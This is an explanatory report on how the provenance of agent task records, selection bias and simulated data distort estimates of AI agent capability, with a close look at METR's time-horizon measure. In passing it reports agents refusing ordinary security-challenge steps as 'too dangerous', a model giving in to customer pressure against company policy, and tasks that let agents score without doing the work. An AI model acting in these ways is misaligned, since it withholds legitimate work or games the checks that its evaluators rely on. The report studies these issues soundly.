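# How dataset provenance affects the validity of AI agent capability and risk estimates

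## What agent task records are and what is estimated from them

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions. It may run code, search the web, edit files or send messages, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. An agent task record describes one attempt at a task. It covers the task, the agent's set-up, what the agent did, how the attempt ended and how people were involved. Researchers, companies and governments gather these records into datasets that range from a few hundred entries to hundreds of thousands. They use the datasets to estimate what agents can do, how often agents make mistakes and how often a person has to step in.

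Developers and regulators use AI evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and firms use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks, according to earlier work cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025). The way records got into the dataset can make an estimate wrong before any statistical analysis begins.

The definition of "agent" affects which records a dataset includes, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no standard one. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent works in a loop and determines for itself how to do the task. It classifies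 a system that calls a tool mainly to answer a user's request as a chatbot. An assistant that looks up tomorrow's weather would probably be included in a dataset built on Anthropic's definition but not in one built on the narrower definition.

### The parts of a record

The record below is invented, as are its model and its task.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix a date-handling bug in a calendar program; a skilled programmer needs about 40 minutes |
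| Model and version | Model A, release of 3 March 2026; limit of 2 million tokens |
| Scaffold | Command line and file editor; no web access; at most 200 steps |
| Steps | 61 tool calls in 18 minutes; full log on file |
| Outcome | Success: all 14 hidden tests pass |
| Human involvement | One approval, for installing a package, at step 22 |
| Date | 14 May 2026 |

The scaffold is the software that makes a model an agent by giving it tools, prompts and feedback. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token limit caps how much work the agent can do. Both fields matter because a success rate depends on the whole set-up, not only the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%, and others in which cybersecurity agents kept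 improving as evaluators let them use more tokens.

The log, also called a "trajectory" or "transcript", is the step-by-step record of the run. Kirgis and colleagues divide it into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as instructions and tool settings. Execution is a loop in which the model writes something that usually triggers a tool, and the tool's result or error message goes back to the model. The outputs are the final submission and its grading, which may be done by a set of unit tests, a matching rule, a language model or a person. Piecing together what the agent saw can be hard because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider each supply part of it.

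In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. Ten independent runs of each challenge gave 400 records. The agents had a Linux machine, could run Bash and Python, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run. There was no limit on time or on the number of flags they submitted, so an agent could keep guessing, which the score alone would not show. The instructions mentioned cybersecurity tasks but did not explicitly mention an evaluation.

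### Where records come from

Datasets of agent records draw on four main sources.

- Benchmark runs put agents through a fixed set of tasks and grade the results. They can show how often a given set-up succeeds on those tasks, and they allow fair comparisons when every agent gets the same tasks under the same conditions.
- Product logs come from people using an agent for purposes of their own. They can show what people ask for, how long the agent works and when people interrupt, but often nobody has checked whether the finished work was right.
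- In experiments with people, researchers recruit participants and watch them work with an agent, often beside a comparison group that has none. Such experiments can show how people and agent behave together and, given the comparison group, what difference the agent makes.
- Synthetic records come from a formula, a random draw or a language model, with no agent having attempted the task. They can show whether a statistical method recovers a value that someone built into the data, and they carry no evidence about how well any agent performs.

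All four have legitimate uses. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used simulated data to help test a method for analysing benchmark scores, as its *New Report* of February 2026 describes. NIST is also piloting ARIA, an evaluation programme that includes field tests with human users. A NIST official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* expects such tests to help reveal unforeseen effects.

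Product data can be very large and still partial. Traffic from Anthropic's public API covered thousands of customers, but the company could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it analysed single tool calls. Claude Code, its coding agent, provided whole sessions, but only from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, all from Claude Code.

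Numbers from different sources can look comparable when they measure different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, over roughly the same period, the median turn (from when the agent starts working to when it stops) lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions against comparing these figures directly, because METR's measures how difficult a task is, in human working time, in tests without human interaction, while the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent itself ran, with users free to interrupt.

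### Capability, accuracy and intervention rate

Capability here means success under stated conditions, including how many attempts must succeed. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, and attempts are independent. Its success rate is 80% for a user who needs it to work once, but about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power) for a user who needs it to work five times out of five. Kirgis and colleagues use a five-out-of-five measure for customer-service agents, where reliability matters a great deal.

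Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. On an exam, it is nearly the same as capability, because each question is a task with one output. The two can differ for agents, because a single task can require many outputs. If an agent's task is to file 100 invoices correctly and it misfiles three, its accuracy is 97%, but it has failed the task. Researchers at Princeton University, who evaluated 14 frontier models in more than 500 benchmark runs, told NIST that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" and asked for reliability to become an objective in its own right.

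The intervention rate is how often people step into an agent's work, measured per tool call, turn, session or task. Anthropic counted an average of 5.4 interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff in August 2025 and 3.3 in December.

### Provenance, target population and validity

Provenance is the history of a dataset: where the records came from, who made or collected them, and how those people selected and processed them before the analysis. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and report that outsiders often cannot trace who made a benchmark dataset, when or how. Reuse makes this problem worse, and one study they cite found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers were reused from other domains.

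The target population is the set of tasks, users and agent set-ups that an estimate is about. NIST distinguishes two targets that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark includes only some of the questions in that wider set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

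Whether a dataset fits its target depends on inclusion probability, the chance that a given task or run ends up in the dataset. Nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled came from software engineering, but this does not mean that half of all agents write software. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls and an agent that books a restaurant table makes two. The coding agent then has 100 times as many chances to enter the sample. Anthropic says that the sample reflects the volume of agent activity and not necessarily the distribution of deployments.

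A result has internal validity if it is right for the runs measured. Dubois and colleagues read some of the logs after agents scored unexpectedly low on their security challenges, and found agents refusing key steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. Such failures are weak evidence about skill. A result has external validity if it carries over to other tasks, users and settings. Kirgis and colleagues found that two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal scores on a simulated airline help desk. But GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pressed for an exception to company policy, so an airline with pushy customers would see a difference between the models that isn't reflected in their scores.

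Whether a flaw affects internal or external validity depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. A token limit that cuts runs short is a problem for internal validity if the claim is about an agent's general ability at cyberattacks. If the claim covers only that model with that scaffold and limit, the measurement is fine, and external validity becomes a problem when someone applies the result to other setups.

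### The selection-bias identity

Selection bias is the error that arises when the chance of entering the dataset is related to the outcome. Its size follows from a short piece of algebra. In words: the average in the dataset minus the average in the target population equals the covariance between the outcome and being in the dataset, divided by the share of the population that the dataset captures. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In symbols, let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let S be 1 for a run in the dataset and 0 for one outside it:

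E[Y | S=1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S=1)

Here E is an average over the target population and P(S=1) is the share captured. The average inside the dataset is E[YS] / P(S=1), because S is 0 for every run outside it. The covariance is by definition E[YS] − E[Y]·P(S=1), so dividing it by P(S=1) gives the gap, which is the dataset average minus E[Y]. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, bases his analysis of large datasets on this identity and stresses that it is exact and requires no assumption about how the data arose.

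A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. An agent attempts 500 easy tasks and succeeds on 90% of them, then attempts 500 hard tasks and succeeds on 30%. The dataset captures 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Within each group, whether a task is captured does not depend on whether the agent succeeded.

| | All tasks | Successes | Tasks in the dataset | Successes in the dataset |
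|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 |
| Hard | 500 | 150 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

The true rate is 60%, but the dataset gives 78%. The identity accounts for this 18-point gap. E[YS] is 390 out of 1,000, or 0.39, so the covariance is 0.39 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.09, and dividing that by 0.50 gives 0.18. Every record in the dataset is correct, and so are the success rates within each group, so someone could safely use it to study easy tasks alone. If the capture rates were swapped, the dataset would give 42% for the same agent, and if they were equal, it would give 60%.

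### More records of the same kind

Suppose we collect more data by enlarging the pool of tasks, while the capture rates stay at 80% and 20%. The table gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions if the records were a random sample.

| Records | Success rate in the dataset | 95% confidence interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 66.5% to 89.5% | 60% |
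| 5,000 | 78% | 76.9% to 79.1% | 60% |
| 500,000 | 78% | 77.9% to 78.1% | 60% |

As the number of records grows, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. The truth lies about 3 standard errors from the estimate at 50 records and about 307 at 500,000. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) gives the general rule for close elections. If the share of the population captured and the correlation between selection and outcome stay constant, the distance in standard errors grows with the square root of the number of records. Meng named this growth in false confidence the big data paradox.

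Meng also splits the gap into three factors: the correlation between being in the dataset and the outcome; √((1−f)/f), where f is the share of the population captured; and the standard deviation of the outcome. In the example they are about 0.37, 1 and 0.49, which multiply to 0.18. Extra records help only by raising f. By mean squared error, the 500,000 records give an estimate about as accurate as one from seven tasks drawn at random. A correlation of 0.37 is large, but much smaller ones also reduce accuracy in big populations. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a survey and planning to vote for Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

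*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points then, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

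A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that this framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and cannot determine whether a survey tracks trends well. The objection about other errors is right, and Meng restricts the identity to data whose recorded values can be trusted. With agents, a grader that passes bad work adds error beyond the selection bias. Trends also need care, since the Facebook vaccine survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. In agent data, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 while its longest turns became somewhat shorter, and Anthropic suspects that the change in users partly explains this.

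Nobody can calculate the covariance from the dataset alone, because it contains only runs with S=1 and no information about the others. Bradley and colleagues could calculate it only because official dose counts existed. Agent datasets seldom have an outside count like that, so their provenance is the main evidence of how large the bias might be and in which direction.

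## Find out whether the records come from real agent runs

The selection-bias identity takes for granted that every record describes a run. If a formula or a random draw produced the records, there is no true success rate behind them, and careful sampling cannot help. It is hard to tell from a spreadsheet alone, because a column of success rates can look much the same whether someone measured it or made it up. The check has four steps:

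1. Trace the file to its first publisher.
2. Look for an account of how the publisher collected the records.
3. Ask for logs.
4. Test the numbers.

Evidence that somebody actually ran the agents has to come from the first three steps. The statistical tests in the fourth step are easier to start with because they need only the file, but they can't do more than raise doubts about a dataset.

### Trace the file to its first publisher

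Users often get a dataset from a site that copied it from another site. For example, the data site Baselight carries *AI Agents Market & Performance Overview (2026)* from Kaggle and lists Kaggle as the publisher. Anyone can upload a dataset to Kaggle, so Kaggle is only the host. The uploader is the person to ask about where the records came from, and their user name appears to be part of the table's identifier.

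Medical research shows the risk of not checking where records come from. In *Evidence of Unreliable Data and Poor Data Provenance*, Gibson, Barnett and colleagues (2026) checked two Kaggle datasets of patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against the nine provenance items in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Researchers had used the two datasets in 125 studies of prediction models, and three of the models showed evidence of use in clinical practice.

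A host's approval does little to show where a dataset's records came from, and popularity doesn't show it either. Gibson told The Medical Republic, for *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, that his team raised the problem with Kaggle, which replied that the datasets were legitimate and broke none of its policies. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, a July preprint justified using the stroke table by saying it is widely adopted in machine learning. The two files have been used in 125 studies, but their origin is still unknown.

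The Australian university QUT (2026) reported that by July 2026 journals had retracted seven articles that used these datasets. The reason given in two notices quoted by Retraction Watch was that the data's "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed". A journal can retract an article on those grounds without proof that anyone invented the patients. The same standard seems right for agent records, so anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from a file should be able to show where it came from.

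Searching for the file's name can turn up studies that used it, and one of them may describe how the data were collected. The search can also show how widely researchers have used a doubtful file. In Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, Gibson recalls finding another paper with questionable data by typing "Kaggle" and "stroke" into Google Scholar.

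Some deposits make tracing easy. The research archive Zenodo holds a version of *Agents in the Wild* (2025) dated 12 November 2025, with a link to the project's code and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents. Users can use it to confirm that their copy matches the original, but not that the contents are true.

### Look for an account of how the records came about

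The "Agentic AI Performance Dataset 2025" is a Kaggle table whose file name includes the date 22 June 2025. The GitHub user lisaoliv lists its 26 columns in *agents*, for a dashboard about the performance of autonomous agents. The table has 5,000 agent identifiers, 16 agent types and 10 models. Each agent has an autonomy level from 1 to 10, and a true/false column records whether it needed human help.

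On the data's origin, lisaoliv gives only the dataset's title and its CC0 licence, which lets anyone reuse the file without asking. The description doesn't say who collected the data or how, and no published study appears to either. The right label for the table is therefore "provenance unknown". The evidence doesn't justify calling the data synthetic or quoting its success rates as facts about agents.

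Even if every row were genuine, it would be unclear what each one represents. A success rate normally summarises several attempts, but no column counts attempts, and the timestamp is supposed to record when "the task" ran. Each row might average many runs, or the rate might be somebody's score for a single run. The description also gives no rule for assigning the autonomy level and doesn't identify who assigned it. The dataset has columns for processor use and "edge compatibility", but none for the scaffold, the wording of the task, the grader or the log.

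Exgentic, a project that publishes the Open Agent Leaderboard, provides much more information. Its data file lists the benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, and points to the project's code and paper. A sceptical reader can look up the tasks and try to repeat some of the runs. This counts as an account of how the records were collected because it contains claims that someone else could find to be false.

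### When the account discloses a simulation

Sometimes a paper's description of its data shows that the records do not come from real agent runs. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes eleven metrics for judging agents and comes from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. It compares four agent designs in five fields, including insurance claims and contract review, and reports that a "Hybrid" design performed best. That design completed 88.8% of its goals and had an autonomy index (one minus the number of human interventions per step) of 0.93.

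No agent reviewed a contract or processed a claim. The paper discloses this in its abstract, which describes a "simulated experiment", and explains the method later. Each design had a mean and a standard deviation for every metric, taken from a literature review and expert consultation. The simulation then adjusted for the difficulty of each field, added random noise and drew 3,000 task outcomes, 750 per design.

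In a simple version of this procedure, each simulated task succeeds with probability q, the success rate the programmer entered for a design, adjusted for difficulty. Over n tasks, the share of successes will be close to q, with a standard error of √(q(1−q)/n), or about 1.5 percentage points for q = 0.8 and n = 750. The paper's appendix prints the input for one design, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. The programmed mean was 82% before any adjustment for difficulty, and the simulated completion rate was 79.3%. Simulating more tasks would bring the completion rate closer to the adjusted input, but the authors would learn nothing more about ReAct agents.

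The adaptability results show the assumptions most clearly. The table gives the gain in goal completion, in percentage points, when an agent receives a few examples of the task beforehand.

| Design | Healthcare | Finance | Marketing | Legal | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Tool-Augmented | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
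| Hybrid | 27 | 27 | 21 | 27 | 25 |

Each design gains the same number of points in every field, except that the Hybrid design gains less than its usual 27 points in the two fields where its score reaches 100%. The appendix describes 50 test tasks in each condition. With 50 real tasks, chance alone would move each gain by roughly 9 points, so five identical gains would be extremely unlikely. Half of the starting rates are also impossible for a single pass through 50 tasks. A rate of 67%, for example, would require 33.5 successes.

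AlShikh and colleagues then test whether the designs differ significantly. A significance test checks whether a difference is larger than chance would readily produce. Here the programmer entered the differences, so the test can only show whether there were enough draws to detect them. Suppose two designs have inputs of 85% and 86%. A test would probably find no significant difference with 750 draws each, but it would find a highly significant one with 100,000 draws each, even though the extra draws add no information about agents.

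The reported statistical test also doesn't match the paper's results. The paper reports an F-statistic of 18.73 from an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between designs with the variation within them. Recalculating F from the 20 printed completion rates (four designs in five fields) gives about 2.8, below the usual 5% threshold of about 3.2. The paper also reports a total sum of squares of 1,604, but the printed rates give about 716. That difference is far too large to come from rounding.

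To its credit, the paper lists the simulated data first among its limitations and calls real-world validation "essential". But it also presents the simulation as "Empirical Validation" and draws conclusions from it about which design a business should choose. It suggests that the Tool-Augmented design recovers well from errors because it can retry failed tool calls, but no tool calls took place. The appendix gives detailed instructions for expert graders, who are not to know which agent they are grading, and a reader who starts there could easily believe that such graders took part. The exercise does show how to calculate the eleven metrics.

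### Ask for the logs

If the publisher claims that the runs were real, the reviewer should next ask for full logs for a sample of records. The reviewer should pick the records at random, because the publisher could pick them all from a small genuine part of the file. For each record, the reviewer can then check whether the tool results fit the commands, whether the recorded times are consistent, and whether rerunning the grader on the final output gives the recorded outcome.

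A small random sample can show whether many of the records lack a real run. If a tenth of the records have no run behind them, the chance that 30 random picks include at least one of those is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. So if the publisher can produce a convincing log for all 30, the share of records without a run is probably below 10%.

A language model can write a plausible log, so a log that looks convincing may not come from a real run. Details that other people also hold, such as a change to a public code repository or a model provider's usage records, are harder to fake. A company may have honest reasons to refuse a request for its logs, since product logs can contain customers' private data or trade secrets. It may only be able to let an outside reviewer look at a sample on its premises. A refusal leaves the records unverified, but it isn't evidence of fabrication.

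### Test the numbers

Sometimes the publisher doesn't answer, and the file is the only evidence. The columns of the Kaggle table show which signs suggest that records may not come from real runs, and why each sign also has an innocent explanation.

**Hard cut-offs.** According to lisaoliv, success rates in the table run from 0.30 to 0.98, accuracy from 0.40 to 0.96 and efficiency from 0.30 to 0.89. So of 5,000 agents, on tasks with complexity levels from 1 to 10, none failed every time or succeeded every time. A random-number generator with a set minimum and maximum would produce limits like these, but so would a publisher who dropped the weakest agents or a scoring scheme with a built-in floor. Plotting the whole distribution helps, because real scores often thin out towards their extremes, while generated ones may stop abruptly or pile up at the limit.

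**Flat distributions.** If someone draws 5,000 values uniformly at random between two limits and sorts them into ten equal bins, each bin will hold about 500, and most counts will fall between 458 and 542. An outcome column this flat is suspicious, because there is no obvious reason for a success rate of 35% to be as common as one of 75%. A flat column for task difficulty is much less suspicious in a benchmark, whose designers may have wanted equal numbers of tasks at every level, but it would be odd in product logs, because people don't spread their requests evenly.

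**Implausible models.** The table's ten models include GPT-4o, from 2024, and Transformer-XL, a 2019 research model that predates the practice of training models to follow instructions. Transformer-XL would be a strange choice for an agent in mid-2025, though a researcher might include it as a historical baseline. Combinations of columns can provide stronger evidence than single columns. For example, Falcon-180B's 180 billion parameters take up about 360 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a row lists this model in the "Mobile" environment with a few hundred megabytes of memory in use, either the phone was only sending requests to a server or nobody ran the model.

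**Missing model versions** are only weak evidence that the records don't come from real runs, because many people who run real agents forget to write the version down. But "Claude-3.5" or "GPT-4o" could mean any of several releases, so nobody can repeat the run.

**Difficulty unrelated to success.** This is probably the most useful test, because in real runs agents usually do worse on harder tasks. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark with six domains such as email and calendars, Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 82.3 on one-turn tasks to 51.2 on seven-turn tasks. It also fell from 78.2 to 62.3 as the number of available tools rose from one to seven. Records made by filling each column of a table with separate random draws won't show this pattern.

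The test is to calculate the correlation between difficulty and success. For n independent records with no real relationship, the correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n−1). With 5,000 records that is 0.014, so chance correlations will mostly stay within ±0.03. If the turn scores in *GuardianAgentBench* were chances of success and fell in a straight line over seven equally common levels, the correlation would be about −0.22, far outside that range. The calculation takes a minute with the Kaggle file, but there appears to be no published result.

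A correlation near zero still wouldn't prove that the records are fake. People may give their hardest tasks to their best agents, which hides the effect of difficulty. Opposite patterns can also cancel out. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells evaluation tools, analysed 1,781 of Exgentic's public runs. Coding agents that failed used more tokens than those that succeeded, because they kept making unproductive attempts, while customer-service agents that failed used fewer, because they gave up early. If the two groups were pooled, token use could look unrelated to failure, even though every run was real.

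The ±0.03 also depends on the records being independent. If 5,000 records come from 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, there are only 50 difficulty values to compare. When outcomes depend mostly on the task, correlations as large as ±0.28 can easily arise by chance. So it helps to count the distinct tasks before interpreting the result.

Passing the tests proves even less than failing them. Every design in the Writer simulation did better in marketing than in law, because the simulation was programmed to make law harder. Its main completion rates also correspond to whole numbers of tasks, unlike the rates in the adaptability results. Anyone who knows about a test can generate data that pass it, and someone who asks a language model for "realistic" records may get such data without trying.

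### What synthetic records are good for

Synthetic records are most useful when someone needs to know the right answer in advance. *A Dataset Capturing Decision Processes, Tool Interactions and Provenance Links* (*Data*, 2026) presents AgentSec, a set of 30 synthetic agent sessions, each covering a different situation, such as a tool that fails or a memory that contradicts an earlier one. A script generates the sessions from fixed random seeds, so others can reproduce them exactly. A second program checks each session against a schema, a set of rules for the fields a record must contain.

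In a small demonstration, AgentSec made two versions of one session. In the first, the agent's decision agreed with the result of its tool call, and in the second, it contradicted the result. The code followed the recorded links between tool results and decisions and flagged the second version. The correct answer was known because the contradiction had been planted, whereas somebody would have to read a real log in full to determine whether it contained one. Researchers can test most analysis software in the same way. Before trusting a program that counts interventions, it makes sense to run it on a file with exactly 17 of them. Researchers could also generate a thousand tables with a realistic link between difficulty and success and see how often the correlation test raises a false alarm.

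AgentSec contains 45 tool calls, of which 73.3% succeed. That rate depends on which situations the team chose to include, and a few more sessions with broken tools would have changed it. The paper says the data are "fully synthetic" and should not be used to measure a model's accuracy or its reliability in deployment. But the abstract gives the 73.3% without the word "synthetic", so a hurried reader could mistake it for a finding about agents.

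The main argument for using synthetic records to compare agents is that real ones are hard to get. AlShikh and colleagues give this as their reason for simulating. The difficulty is genuine, especially for their kind of question, because they wanted large numbers of labelled outcomes from business settings, where the logs are private and experts have to do the grading. A simulation can help plan such a study, for instance by showing how many tasks the study would need to detect a difference of five points.

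Simulated data can't replace a study of real agent runs, but a small real study is often feasible. Dubois and colleagues built their dataset from public challenges, and anyone can download Exgentic's dataset. Suppose a company can only afford to run an agent on 50 of its own tasks, chosen at random, and the agent succeeds on 40. The estimated success rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 91%. Drawing 3,000 results from a formula would give a much narrower interval, but it would estimate the success rate someone chose for the formula rather than the agent's.

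## Check how the tasks and the people were selected

A success rate can be wrong even if every record describes a real run, because somebody chose which tasks the agent would attempt. Many studies also compare agents with people, or people who use agents with people who don't, and their results depend on who took part. The selection-bias identity applies to people as well as to tasks, so if the people who gain most from agents stay out of a study, the measured gain will be too low.

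### How tasks get into a dataset

Public code repositories such as GitHub are an easy source of tasks. SWE-bench, for example, uses reported bugs whose fixes came with tests, because those tests can also grade an agent's fix. This selection leaves out bugs that nobody wrote a test for, code that companies keep private, and problems that programmers solved by talking to a colleague or a customer.

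Experts can also write tasks from scratch and keep them secret. But they usually want tasks that a newcomer can understand from the instructions and a program can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended tasks and value judgements, none of the tasks involve other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

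Companies can collect tasks from their staff's work, as OpenAI does when it measures how often agents complete the work its researchers give them. These tasks can be as vague and messy as real work often is, but the dataset includes only work that someone chose to give to an agent.

Researchers can also ask participants to submit tasks they were going to do anyway. Unlike hired testers, these participants know the background to the tasks. But they may hold back tasks they don't want to do under the study's conditions, as many software developers did in METR's experiment.

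Choosing tasks that have clear instructions and can be graded automatically probably makes success rates higher than they would be on ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

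### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a useful case to study because METR publishes its data and has examined many of the weaknesses itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure as a way to compare models of very different abilities, such as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task.
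2. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the chance of success is 50%.

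An invented agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 0.6 would have these predicted success rates:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For this agent, that is 4 hours divided by about 10, or 24 minutes. Someone who needs the agent to work four times out of five should plan around 24-minute tasks.

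A 50% success rate near the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the suite had contained more of the tasks that GPT-5 always solves, its horizon would have been longer, even if the tasks took people the same amount of time.

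### How the horizon depends on the suite

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it updated 53 others (METR, 2026). The tasks it removed or updated generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or an easy way to score well without doing the work. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
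|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | +29% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one, although neither model had changed. METR also switched to different software for running the agents, but that doesn't explain why Opus 4.5's horizon rose. With the new software and the old tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 30 minutes, so the increase came from the new tasks and from chance.

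The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. So the horizon describes an agent's performance on a particular collection of tasks that isn't a random sample of any defined population of work.

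The collection has the fewest tasks at the lengths needed to test the strongest models. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but only five of 16 hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, which discusses the older suite, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies already train their models to do. A company could therefore raise its model's score a lot without meaning to game the measure, even if the model improved little at other work.

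A few tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, although only 34 of the 228 tasks are public. METR traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between 0% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in between 86% and 100%. METR thinks these scores are legitimate because the model is good at this type of optimisation problem. The problem is therefore task selection, since a suite with five different long tasks could have given a horizon hours shorter.

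Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and make it cross 50% at a longer task length. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks that few tasks were long enough to constrain its curve.

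METR's confidence intervals account for some of this. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) stresses that Opus 4.5's original interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate it, METR repeatedly drew random sets of task families, tasks and attempts from the suite and refitted the curve each time. This shows how much the horizon might vary with other tasks of the same kinds, but not with kinds of task that the suite doesn't contain.

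Even so, the long-term trend is real. On the new suite, the horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, roughly a 90-fold increase, while changing the suite shifted individual models' estimated horizons by at most 57%. The choice of tasks matters much more when someone compares two recent models or says that an agent can do "a day's work".

By February 2026 METR (2026) was describing the new suite as nearly saturated, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish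 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the "week" depends heavily on how well people can guess a task's length.

### Where the human times come from

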